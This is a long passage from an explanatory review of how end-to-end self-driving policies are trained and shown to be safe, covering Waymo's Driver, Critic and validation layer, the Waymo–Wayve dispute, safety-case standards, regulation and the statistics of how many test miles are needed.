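Paths chosen from a stock list may represent mistakes the policy would never make. *RefineDrive* (2026) instead runs the current policy on its training scenes, collects the collisions and road departures it causes, and trains the policy on corrected versions of them.

*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) starts from DiffusionDrive, a leading planner, and adds training penalties for leaving the road, coming too close to others and moving abruptly. While the planner is running, it also makes small variations on the preferred path, such as 5% more or less speed, scores them along with the planner's second and third choices, and picks the safest. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans against recorded traffic, DiffusionDrive failed catastrophically in 653 of 12,146 scenes, and DriveSafer in 340.

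That is a reduction of 48%, nearly all of it from scenes in which the car left the permitted area, which fell from 448 to 154. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose only from 98.2 to 98.3. Checking a path against a map is easier than predicting what other people will do. The method also assumes that the car knows its position to within a fraction of a lane. After the improvement, 2.8% of the plans were still catastrophic, in scenes that the benchmark drew from ordinary recorded traffic.

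### Driving learned without human drivers

All the methods above start from human driving. In 2025, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple published a study that used none. They trained a policy by self-play in their simulator, Gigaflow, with copies of the policy driving every vehicle. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that self-play is attractive because the traffic improves along with the policy, so the situations get harder without anyone having to design them.

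*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that Gigaflow's policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). The paper describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach, with the eventual aim of driving in Tartu, Estonia. Its models did not reach Gigaflow's performance.

The 3 million kilometres come from traffic made up of copies of the policy, which can settle on any convention that works among themselves. When a parked van blocks one lane, for example, they might all learn that the car on the blocked side goes first. Two copies would never collide there, but a human driver coming the other way would expect the car on the blocked side to wait. *SPACeR* (2025) argues more generally that policies trained only to maximise rewards may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. It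 proposes rewarding self-play for resembling a model of human traffic, which makes training depend on human demonstrations again.

Self-play also usually skips perception. *Pictura* (2026) points out that every agent in a simulator as fast as Gigaflow acts on exact information about the scene that onboard sensors can hardly supply. Researchers have begun to address this. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains on simple rendered images. *DriveZero* (2026) first trains a policy by reinforcement learning, then uses that policy's drives instead of human ones to teach a planner that sees only camera images.

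Gigaflow is good evidence that a policy can learn to avoid collisions and stay on the road without demonstrations, provided that someone writes the rewards and the simulator supplies the facts. It is much weaker evidence that a car can drive among people without demonstrations, because the policy still needs some source for how people behave. Self-play doesn't remove the coverage problem either. Copies of a car will produce all sorts of awkward merges, but they will never encounter a mattress on the motorway unless a programmer has put mattresses in the simulator.

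### Waymo's simulator and critic

Waymo adapts one large neural network, its Foundation Model, into three: a Driver that proposes paths, a Simulator that generates traffic and sensor readings for simulated driving, and a Critic that judges driving. These are too big to run in a car or over hundreds of millions of simulated miles, so Waymo trains smaller versions to reproduce their behaviour.

Engineers can change a recorded scene by describing the weather or time of day in text, and can separately specify the road users and traffic lights. The Simulator then produces matching camera and lidar data. For example, a recording of a car cutting across three lanes on a clear afternoon can be changed to show the same manoeuvre in rain at night. This helps with the long tail because a hazard recorded once can supply many examples. But a person or search procedure must still propose the change, and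 the generated version is only as accurate as the model's predictions of how cars behave on a wet road.

Training runs in two loops. In the first, the Driver practises in simulation by reinforcement learning, with rewards and penalties for its actions. In the second, the Critic searches the logs of driverless trips for poor driving, Waymo generates better alternatives, and the Driver trains on them. The Simulator and Critic then test the new version before the company's safety review. The second loop resembles DAgger because the Driver learns from situations that its own policy reached, but a model has largely replaced the human expert.

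Waymo says that it once relied heavily on manual driving and that its driverless mileage now "far exceeds manual data". The gap must be large, since the company's published scaling study used 5.6 million miles from safety drivers and its driverless cars have covered more than 200 million. The driverless miles include situations that a cautious human would have avoided but a robotaxi gets into. They still lack situations that the current Driver avoids or that occur outside its service area. They are also demonstrations by the system that Waymo wants to improve, so their value for training depends heavily on how well the Critic distinguishes good driving from bad.

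Waymo says that without a discerning Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". A Critic built on the same Foundation Model may not remove that risk. One possible case is Koopman's example of a construction worker holding a stop sign. If the shared model represents every stop sign as fixed, the Driver will set off too soon, the Simulator will never generate a worker turning the sign round, and the Critic will rate the early departure as normal.

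Suppose the Driver makes a dangerous mistake in one scene in 10,000 and the Critic misses one mistake in 100. If their errors are independent, one scene in a million contains an uncaught mistake. If the Critic misses half of the Driver's mistakes because it shares the gaps that caused them, the rate is about one in 20,000, which is 50 times as high.

Waymo has some protection against this. A critic that analyses a log afterwards can use information about what happened next, which the Driver did not have. A collision or a complaint is evidence that does not depend on the model's judgement, and the company also uses feedback from riders and communities and the judgement of its engineers. These safeguards work best for mistakes that had consequences. If a mistake happened to harm nobody, the Critic's judgement may be the only evidence of it. Waymo does not report in its two accounts of the system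 how often the Critic misses mistakes that people find.

### How a path passes or fails

Training of any kind leaves some mistakes, so Waymo's onboard validation layer checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. It blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and says it draws on reinforcement learning and on reasoning inspired by generative AI, although Gravell presumed that it was not learned.

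Waymo does not describe the individual tests, but the parked van example shows how such a check could work. The car is travelling at 8 metres per second, the van is 40 metres ahead, and the cyclist is 70 metres away and approaching at 5 metres per second. The Driver's proposed path crosses the centre line after 25 metres and returns after 60.

1. The check finds that the car would be in the oncoming lane from about 3.1 to 7.5 seconds from now.
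2. It projects the cyclist forward and finds that the two would meet after 5.4 seconds, beside the van.
3. Since the car would still be in the cyclist's lane, the path fails.
4. The system asks for another path or falls back on a prepared one, such as braking to a stop behind the van.

Stopping behind the van and creeping forward until the cyclist has gone by both pass the check, which can approve them without ranking them. It needs a few positions and speeds, whereas the engineer who tried to write the whole decision needed at least fifteen factors and a way of weighing them.

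The check has two weaknesses. First, it works only if the car has detected the cyclist. Waymo states that the part of its network that generates paths also produces signals for validating them, and a separate layer that receives the same wrong information can approve the same wrong path. Second, the check can raise false alarms. If the layer wrongly rejects one path in 10,000 and checks ten a second, it interrupts the car needlessly about every 17 minutes. Unnecessary braking is dangerous on a motorway. Engineers can loosen the limits to avoid it, but then the layer approves more bad paths.

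### Waymo and Wayve on the need for separate checks

Waymo and Wayve publicly disagreed in 2026 about whether a learned driver needs such a layer. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, said that a system trained purely end to end cannot "meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale. He argued that even the best models hallucinate and that a car cannot try again when this happens. He said that Waymo had tried the same tools as its rivals, but he gave no figures. Wayve's Vijay Badrinarayanan argued that conventional safety logic becomes brittle in the unusual cases where a car most needs it.

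Both companies have money at stake. Axios says the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour its own head start in testing and driving data. Wayve has raised $2.8 billion, according to TimesLIVE, and hopes to license its software to almost any carmaker. It advertises that it can enter a new city without mapping the roads or writing code for local quirks, so a requirement for separate rules and maps would damage its main selling point. Eiichi Akashi, technology chief at Nissan, a Wayve customer, called Wayve's system the "most advanced" but said it was difficult to see how the system makes decisions.

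The two systems differ less than the argument suggests. Wayve's network also produces a safety map of the surrounding traffic and identifies safe paths, so neither company relies only on the first path its system generates. They disagree about whether the check should be separate from the network that drives. Waymo has the better case for keeping it separate, though it has published no comparison to prove it. A check inside the same network is more likely to fail when the driving does, and it is harder for outsiders to test separately.

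Wayve's objection is stronger against rules based on traffic law than against those based on physical limits, which have few exceptions. One check on stopping distance, like the minimum gap in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, works for almost any obstacle, so engineers have to enumerate very little. But a check that forbids crossing an unbroken line would trap the car behind the van, and one that forbids passing a red light would stop it when a police officer waves it through. Engineers then have to write the exceptions, and the list starts to resemble the rulebook they had hoped to leave behind, although a rejected path needs only a safe fallback, not a complete account of good driving. They could instead train the check to recognise the exceptions, as Waymo may do, judging by its description of its layer. But a learned check needs examples of police officers at red lights, which are as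 scarce in its data as in the Driver's.

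## The structure of a safety case for a driver trained on demonstrations

No method in the previous section eliminates dangerous driving. Someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and a safety case sets out the grounds for that judgement.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), an account of Waymo's method, traces safety cases to other industries, which often wrote them only after a disaster.

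*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim states a property of the system, such as "the car never pulls out round a parked van into the path of a cyclist". Evidence establishes a relevant fact, such as that the car made no such mistake in 2,000 simulated encounters. An argument connects the two, here by explaining why simulated cyclists are a fair substitute for real ones. A defeater is a reason to doubt any of these. For example, if no simulated cyclist ever swerves round a pothole, the 2,000 encounters are much weaker evidence than they seem.

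According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a developer has to refute a defeater, mitigate it or openly accept it as a residual doubt. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends actively searching for defeaters and recording them to combat confirmation bias. Otherwise, a company that wants to launch a service may collect only favourable evidence.

In this industry, "safe" means the absence of unreasonable risk. Favarò and colleagues take the definitions from international standards. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a risk is unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the context. An acceptance criterion turns this into something a developer can check, such as "the taxis injure cyclists no more often than careful drivers do on the same streets". A validation target gives the criterion a number. The definition therefore allows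 for a taxi that sometimes hurts people, and whoever sets the number largely decides how much harm is acceptable.

### "It drives like a good human"

The simplest safety case for a policy trained on demonstrations has three premises:

1. The demonstrators drive safely.
2. The policy drives like the demonstrators.
3. Anything that drives like a safe driver is safe.

Each fault described in the earlier sections defeats one of them.

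| Fault | Premise it defeats | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Habits that good drivers share, such as rolling stops | The demonstrators drive safely | Skilled people also break rules that protect others |
| Rare hazards missing from the data | The policy drives like them | Nobody has compared the two in those situations |
| Errors that accumulate | The policy drives like them | The likeness holds only where the demonstrators went |
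| Causal confusion | The policy drives like them | It brakes when they do, but because of a different signal |
| Averaging | The policy drives like them | It takes a path between theirs that none of them took |
| Information the sensors lack | Driving like a safe driver is safe | The driver had checked for a hazard that the car cannot see |
| Small departures close to other people | Driving like a safe driver is safe | A path that is nearly the driver's can still hit someone |

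The likeness in the second premise would also have to be extremely close. Suppose a policy drives like a safe human except in one mile in 1,000, and one in 10,000 of those exceptional miles results in a death. The exceptions alone would then cause one death every 10 million miles, ten times the rough human rate of one per 100 million. The policy would still look excellent in most tests, because it would match its demonstrators in 99.9% of miles.

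People accept a similar argument for learner drivers, whom an examiner watches for less than an hour before letting them drive anywhere. But the examiner can assume that the learner knows what a mattress is, that children run after balls and that a man holding a stop sign may turn it round, while nobody can assume that a network knows these things. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) cites studies in which end-to-end models often relied on statistical patterns instead of the traffic facts that govern safety, so their competence on familiar routes did not carry over to rare ones.

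The argument still has some force, because a car that behaves like an ordinary driver is easier for others to predict, and closely matching human driving on varied roads is good evidence of everyday competence. But a developer needs further claims to make the safety case for a driverless taxi.

### A fuller case, claim by claim

Imagine a driverless taxi service in the centre of a city, on roads with limits of up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in any weather except snow and fog. The top claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk there. Six claims support it:

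1. The training data represent the operational design domain.
2. The demonstrators drove acceptably.
3. The policy stays safe when its own actions affect what happens next.
4. The car detects unfamiliar situations and handles them.
5. The operator monitors the fleet and acts on what it finds.
6. The developer re-examines the case for every software update.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) offers developers reusable arguments for safety monitors and for systems that change over time, along with generic defeaters.

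**The data represent the domain.** Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, want developers to show that data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the taxi, relevance means, among other things, that the recording cars had their cameras mounted in the same positions as the taxi's. Completeness means that they drove in every kind of light and weather in the domain. Accuracy means that each recorded steering movement is matched to the right camera image. Balance means that the data include enough turns and obstructions among the straight driving. The developer can document all of this with counts, and should also keep a separate set of verification data that is not used in training.

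The strongest defeater is that engineers measure completeness against dimensions they listed themselves. With four kinds of light, three of weather and eight road layouts, a fleet can drive in all 96 combinations many times and never record a worker turning a stop sign round. The developer can estimate this gap with the Good-Turing formula but can't close it. The estimate goes into the safety case as a residual doubt, which the car's handling of unfamiliar situations has to address.

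**The demonstrators drove acceptably.** Software can check recordings for speed at stop lines and clearance from cyclists, and reviewers can judge the rest. The developer should list in writing which breaches of traffic law it accepts, such as crossing the centre line to pass a parked van. How reviewers settle disagreements also matters. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when retinal specialists resolved disputed labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.

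Drivers may act on things the taxi's sensors miss, so the claim about the demonstrations has to be that the driving was acceptable given what the taxi can observe. A reviewer who watches only the road ahead may not be able to judge whether it was.

**The policy stays safe in closed loop.** Acceptable evidence includes simulation with traffic that reacts, trials on a test track and supervised driving on the streets of the domain, all with the software that the developer intends to release. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests that an outside body could run without knowing how the car works. One puts the car through set scenarios, such as following another car or having one cut in ahead, at several levels of risk. The other puts it in simulated everyday traffic where dangerous behaviour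 is more common than on real roads, and corrects the crash rate for the difference. If cut-ins occur 100 times too often, for example, each resulting crash counts as a hundredth of one.

Liu and colleagues want tests to include ordinary driving because, according to a study they cite, over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Most driving takes place in such conditions, so the figure doesn't show that they are riskier per mile. It is still a good reason not to test only rare hazards, such as a mattress on the road.

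The strongest defeater is that success in one set of tests may not carry over to another, even when the new hazards are common ones. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extended the Bench2Drive benchmark with 100 scenarios involving roadworks, jaywalking pedestrians and road users hidden from view. The driving score fell from 94.70 to 39.95 for LEAD, Nguyen and colleagues' student model, and from 85.07 to 41.00 for SimLingo, a model that also takes instructions in words. The new scenarios were meant to be challenging, and the results come from simulation, but a taxi will soon encounter roadworks in ordinary service.

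By then, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) had already built a safety case for SimLingo in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*. Its top claim was that the model is sufficiently safe to use in the context of the CARLA simulator. They based its branches on nine operational scenarios, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, but did not include roadworks or hidden pedestrians. They were mainly interested in whether the model rejects dangerous instructions from its user, so they had no reason to list every hazard. Still, a well-structured case can have the same gaps as the list of scenarios it was built from.

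**The car handles unfamiliar situations.** A developer can leave one kind of hazard, such as animals in the road, out of training and measure how often the car detects that something is wrong and responds safely. The onboard checks described earlier also provide evidence. The neuro-symbolic guard, which replaces unsafe commands with the nearest safe ones, cut safety-critical collisions by up to 53% on a set of rare scenarios without retraining the policy.

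However, a network can be confident when it is wrong, and the developer can test it only on surprises that somebody has thought of. In the earlier example of 100,000 kinds of hazard, a vehicle trained on a billion miles met a kind missing from its training data every 110,000 miles. If the car noticed 90% of these, it would miss one every 1.1 million miles, a distance that a large fleet can cover in a day. The car must also respond safely to the hazards it notices, and the usual fallback is to stop, which is a poor choice on a level crossing.

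**The operator monitors the fleet.** The evidence is a record of problems found, the time taken to act on them, and a comparison of the developer's predicted incident rates with the actual rates. The operator also needs the power to suspend the service, and some proof that it would use that power. The main weakness is that the logs depend largely on what the car perceived. If the car passes 20 centimetres from a cyclist it never detected, the log may show an uneventful trip. Complaints from the public and human review of randomly selected raw video can catch some of these cases.

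For each update, the developer should repeat the tests on the new version, compare the results in each category with the old ones, and release the update to a few cars first. In conventional software, engineers can often show which parts of a program a change affects, but retraining a network can alter its behaviour anywhere, so the miles driven by the old version may be weak evidence about the new one. A developer who checked only the combined score in Garcia-Cobo and colleagues' experiments would have released the second fine-tuned version, which had more collisions than the first.

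### Standards without a specification

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed computer or a corrupted steering signal. It provides a well-tested method for tracing and controlling the harm these malfunctions could cause. It is much less useful when the hardware works correctly but the policy drives into a mattress because of how it was trained.

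ISO 21448 was written for hazards of that kind, where nothing has broken but a function is inadequate. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For known hazardous scenarios, such as a courier stepping out from behind a van, the developer has to show that the risk is low enough. The developer also has to search for unknown hazardous scenarios until any that remain are rare enough for the risk to be acceptable. Favarò and colleagues call this search "discovery". This is the coverage problem again. The standard makes it part of the safety case, but it is still difficult to estimate the risk from scenarios nobody has seen.

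ISO/PAS 8800 extends this work to artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers the safety case for the whole system. Neither can provide a statement of what the system should do, which is where traditional safety engineering starts.

AMLAS has six stages, from safety requirements to deployment, and each produces part of the safety argument. In one of its examples, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing. Engineers then turn this into measurable requirements, such as that the box the software draws round a pedestrian be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that would fit. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case, built with AMLAS, for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians.

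Doing the same for "pass the parked van sensibly" is much harder, because there is no single correct path from which to measure a 10% error, and the developer chose demonstrations to avoid defining one. Hawkins and colleagues recognise that people often treat the requirements of a learned system as "implicitly encoded in the data", and that this is part of the appeal of using one. They warn that this creates a serious problem for rare events, because developers still have to show that they control those risks against concrete requirements. AMLAS also concentrates on supervised learning from fixed data, especially classification. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning, but a policy that goes on to learn by trial and error in simulation falls outside that main focus.

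Liu and colleagues object to all these standards because they examine the vehicle's functions and not its behaviour in traffic. They have an interest in finding this gap, since they propose their own tests to fill it, but the gap is real. Their tests count crashes, so they don't need a specification and are fair to any design. But a car could pass them while rolling through stop signs or blocking a street for ten minutes.

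Partial requirements are a reasonable compromise. Engineers can't write down everything good driving involves, but they can require the car to stop fully at a stop sign, keep a minimum gap and not get stuck on a tram line. Developers then use the written rules they removed from the planner as tests. Like an onboard check, these tests only have to catch certain bad paths, but a path can pass all of them and still be foolish.

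### Waymo's published approach

Waymo has published more about its method than most of its rivals, but not the safety case itself. Favarò and colleagues divide hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how it drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as a stranger getting into the car. For behavioural hazards, the company's criteria must account for how severe the harm could be, whether the car or another road user started the conflict, which ability the car needed, whether its equipment was working normally, and whether the criterion applies to single events or overall rates.

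The last distinction matters for an imitation policy. A car with a low overall crash rate could still reliably fail to handle roadworks, and one that passes all of a hundred chosen scenarios could still have a high rate of minor collisions. Waymo therefore uses both kinds of criterion.

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before each release. Several are close to claims in the skeleton:

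- *Collision avoidance.* Waymo simulates conflicts started by other road users and compares the car with a reference driver, such as a model of a person who is unimpaired and looking at the danger.
- *Predicted collision risk.* It combines real collisions and near misses with simulations of what would otherwise have happened, and compares the rate with a human one.
- *Rules of the road.* It translates traffic laws into requirements that engineers can test.
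- *Impeded progress.* It sets targets for improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars.
- *High-severity risk.* It considers how quickly new scenarios with a high potential for injury keep turning up, which is the same idea as counting the kinds of hazard seen only once.
- *Field safety.* It monitors the service and can suspend all or part of it.

The other six cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verification, vulnerable road users, the handling of software bugs and the management of known risks. None of the twelve criteria addresses the training data or the people who supplied it. Favarò and colleagues meant the criteria to suit any technology and left development practices to other documents. A company with more than 200 million driverless miles can also judge its driver mainly by results, but a newcomer has fewer results and so has more need of claims about its data.

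Before Waymo approves a release, specialists report on each criterion, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can also limit the miles a new version may drive, divide those miles between cities and release the version in stages. These controls are a sensible answer to the problem of updates because they limit the harm a wrong prediction can do. The evidence for a new release includes driving by earlier versions that "remain behaviorally relevant". For a retrained network, the value of that evidence depends a good deal on how Waymo decides that the earlier versions are still relevant.

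Waymo has its safety case written by people who did not develop the methods it describes, partly so that they will find defeaters. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited the safety case programme and found that it followed industry guidance and an international standard for assurance. The auditors read policies and interviewed staff but did not test how the car drives, so their finding is evidence only that Waymo has a sound process and applies it.

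Outsiders can't repeat the judgement, because Favarò and colleagues include no numerical targets and describe the final weighing of the twelve criteria as qualitative. They also say that the criteria are not sufficient on their own, and they want industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks. In another post, Waymo (2025) wrote that the industry had no consensus on how to build the case for deployment.

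### What the law requires

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the safety principles for authorised vehicles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher than the average, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A policy that perfectly copied a random sample of traffic would therefore fall short, so a developer has to be able to say whose driving the policy learned from. Waymo's attentive, unimpaired reference driver is a similar idea.

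Part 5 of the Act, in force since 15 May 2026, created permits for automated passenger services, with or without a safety driver. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that by 4 September no operator had completed even the first stage of the process in London.

UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping and EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles both treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that both use human driving as the baseline, but only the EU rules tie the acceptance criteria to the vehicle's operational design domain. It also finds that neither makes clear how a developer should deal with concerns beyond accident statistics. UN negotiators have since been drafting a regulation for automated driving systems in general.

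In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approves a robotaxi company's operational design domain, and the Public Utilities Commission reviews its passenger safety plan. After the department approved a larger domain and a new vehicle for Waymo in November 2025, Waymo (2026) wrote to the commission for approval of an updated plan. Operators must do this when they change their operations in a way that materially affects the plan. A retrained network that drives the same vehicle on the same streets would not obviously count as such a change.

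US federal law defines motor vehicle safety partly in terms of unreasonable risk, so the phrase has legal force there as well. In 2021, Waymo proposed that manufacturers begin by certifying their own safety cases. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which companies would submit independent assessments of their safety processes.

### Wayve in London and Nissan in Japan

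Wayve and Uber did not use the new permits when they launched in London on 3 September 2026. Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit at the wheel, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible throughout the trip. Kaity Fischer, Wayve's vice-president of operations, told CNN that supervised rides also allow the company "to build a safety case" and a track record before it removes the drivers. Ziady reports in *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London* that Wayve has no strict timetable for removing them.

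The rides can supply some of what a safety case needs. They show the policy in closed loop on real streets, with passengers getting in and out, and they give Wayve practice in monitoring a fleet. The service covers all of London except the airports, so the cars meet a wide range of roads. This helps Wayve discover new situations, but the size of the domain makes it harder to claim that the data represent it.

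It is hard to decide how to count the supervisor's interventions, because some prevent a crash and others are merely cautious. Wayve could simulate what the car would have done next, as Waymo does for its predicted collision rate, but the result would depend on how realistic the simulated pedestrians and drivers are. The number of miles needed is a separate problem, covered in the next section.

Nissan, which faces the question as a buyer, plans to deploy Wayve's system in Japan on the Elgrand, a people-mover van, in the year ending March 2028. According to TimesLIVE, its team is still assessing the technology closely. Eiichi Akashi, Nissan's technology chief, has trouble seeing how the system makes decisions, and this affects how much evidence each test provides. The minimum-gap formula depends only on the two cars' speeds and a few fixed values, so an engineer who has tested it at well-chosen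 speeds knows that the colour of the car in front makes no difference. With a network, the colour might matter, so a successful test behind a white van is weaker evidence about a black one, and Nissan needs more tests to support the same claim.

Tests can make up for some of this. Nissan could remove or recolour objects in recorded scenes and check that the planned path changes only when it should, as Guo and colleagues did with SparseDrive. Wayve's safety map might also let engineers check whether the system had registered a pedestrian before it braked. Neither test would reveal every false cue, because engineers would still have to guess which cues to look for.

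## How much evidence testing can give

In 2013, about one person died on American roads for every 92 million miles driven. A robotaxi that has covered a million miles without killing anyone may still be much more dangerous than a human driver, because even a bad driver will usually drive that far without a fatal crash. To learn more, developers can drive the car further, test it in prepared scenarios, or simulate traffic in which dangerous events happen more often.

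### Road miles and the rule of three

Let r be the unknown number of deaths per mile for a car. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). After such a clean record, a developer can rule out any r that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The largest rate that remains satisfies

    e^(−rn) = 0.05,   so   rn = ln 20 ≈ 3   and   r ≤ 3/n

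This is the rule of three: after n miles with no events, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and none could be involved in a death. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

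A safe car can easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one twice as safe has a 22% chance.

The requirement grows much faster when a developer wants to prove a modest improvement. If A is the true improvement and H the human rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula becomes

    n = (1 − A)/A² × (1.645 + 0.842)²/H

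The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Because A is squared, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the miles needed.

| True improvement on human drivers | Miles needed, deaths | Miles needed, reported injuries | Miles needed, reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 16 million | 6.5 million |
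| 20% | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |
| 10% | 51 billion | 720 million | 290 million |
| 5% | 215 billion | 3.1 billion | 1.2 billion |

The figure for a 50% cut in deaths is rough, because the formula works best with more than 30 events and this test would involve about six. All the figures are also optimistic because they treat the human rate as exactly known, though that rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and people don't report every crash. Kalra and Paddock note that a regulator could ask for less, such as proof that a car is at most slightly worse than a human, which would take fewer miles if the car is really better.

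Injuries and crashes are common enough for a large fleet to measure. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would be enough to detect a 20% reduction in injuries, if every mile counted as evidence about its current software. But a low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, because a car might avoid nearly every minor collision and still fail to detect a lorry lying across a motorway.

### Which earlier miles still count

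The rule of three assumes that r stays the same throughout the n miles, but a software update or a new city can change it. The University of York gives an example based on German crash statistics, in which a developer needs 11.6 million collision-free kilometres to show an average of 3.85 million kilometres between collisions. The developer would have to start again after each change to the driving function or its environment, so a company that releases new software every month would have to drive the full distance between releases.

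Starting from zero each time is too strict if most of the driving hasn't changed. Suppose the new version drives differently from the old one in a share d of all miles, and that each of those miles has a probability q of ending in a death. Then

    new death rate ≤ old death rate + d × q

If d is one in 1,000 and the developer will accept an increase of 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, q must be below one in a million. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 million miles of the changed driving without a death. If the developer didn't know what had changed, it would need 3 billion miles of all driving to establish the same limit on the increase. The developer can look for the changed miles by running both versions in simulation from the same recorded scenes.

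This gives a reason to count the old version's miles as evidence about the new one, but the comparison has to include the situations where the two versions differ. If a developer compares them over a million miles and finds no dangerous difference, such differences could still occur up to three times per million miles. A retrained network may drive just as the old one did in ordinary traffic but respond differently to a mattress in the road. Developers can therefore reuse evidence about everyday collisions more safely than evidence about rare hazards.

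A new city changes how often the car meets each kind of situation. Suppose a car has one injury crash per million miles on wide streets and four on narrow ones. Its overall rate would be 1.3 in a city where it drives 90% of its miles on wide streets, and 2.8 in a city where it drives only 40% of them there. The developer can predict this change by calculating the two rates separately, but if the fleet has driven only a million miles on narrow streets, the prediction is based on about four crashes there. If the new city has trams and the old one didn't, the old miles contain no evidence about trams. Waymo says its detailed maps give it a head start on validation in a new place. The maps can show where the tram lines are, but they don't provide evidence of how well the car drives beside them.

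### Scenarios and catalogues

A scenario is a short stretch of traffic with a defined start and defined road users. "Cut-in" is a scenario type, and a car cutting in 12 metres ahead at 50 km/h is one instance of it. Testers can repeat an instance as often as they like without waiting for it to happen on the road.

The simplest coverage measure is the share of the listed types that a tester has tried. A tester who has tried 49 of 50 types has 98% coverage by this count, even if the missing type is following another car. Weighting each type by its frequency, as in the earlier measure of data coverage, corrects this but gives rare hazards almost no weight. Testers can also compare the collection with the operational design domain. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) ask whether scenarios collected from driving data cover all the relevant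 aspects of that domain.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat the completeness of a catalogue as a coupon-collector problem. Someone who collects football stickers in random packets wants to know how many to buy before the album is likely to be full. Here the stickers are scenario types:

1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and calculate how often each occurs.
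2. Add an imaginary type that nobody has found yet, with a chosen probability p, and scale the others down to make room.
3. Simulate drawing scenarios at random until every type has appeared, including the imaginary one. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws, S, that was enough in 99% of the repetitions.
5. If the recordings contain more than S scenarios and nobody has found a new type, stop collecting.

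One example had 45 types of motorway scenario and 50,000 recorded scenarios. For an imaginary type that makes up one scenario in 10,000, S was 46,561, which is below 50,000, so the catalogue passed. For a type that makes up one in 100,000, S was 512,982, so collection had to continue.

The number of known types made almost no difference, because the rarest type takes longest to find. When the imaginary type was the rarest, at one in 1,000, S was between 2,991 and 3,063 at 95% confidence, close to the 3,000 given by the rule of three. The coupon-collector model therefore adds little to that rule in the case that matters most, when the missing type is rarer than all the known ones.

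Suppose a tester checks a finished catalogue against 50,000 new scenarios and finds nothing missing. The omitted types together could still make up 3 in every 50,000 scenarios, so a fleet that meets a million scenarios a day could encounter up to 60 a day that are not in the catalogue.

Like the Good-Turing estimate, the method depends on how people sort the recordings and assumes that the recorded scenarios are independent. Hauer and colleagues used four distributions, three of which they invented. The fourth came from real driving, but earlier researchers had sorted every scenario into one of six types chosen in advance, so they could not have discovered a seventh. Hauer and colleagues also warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains.

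Even a perfect score on the catalogue shows only how the car handles the scenarios listed in it. If the catalogue covers 99.9% of the situations the car meets, a car that passes every test might handle the remaining 0.1% perfectly or crash every time.

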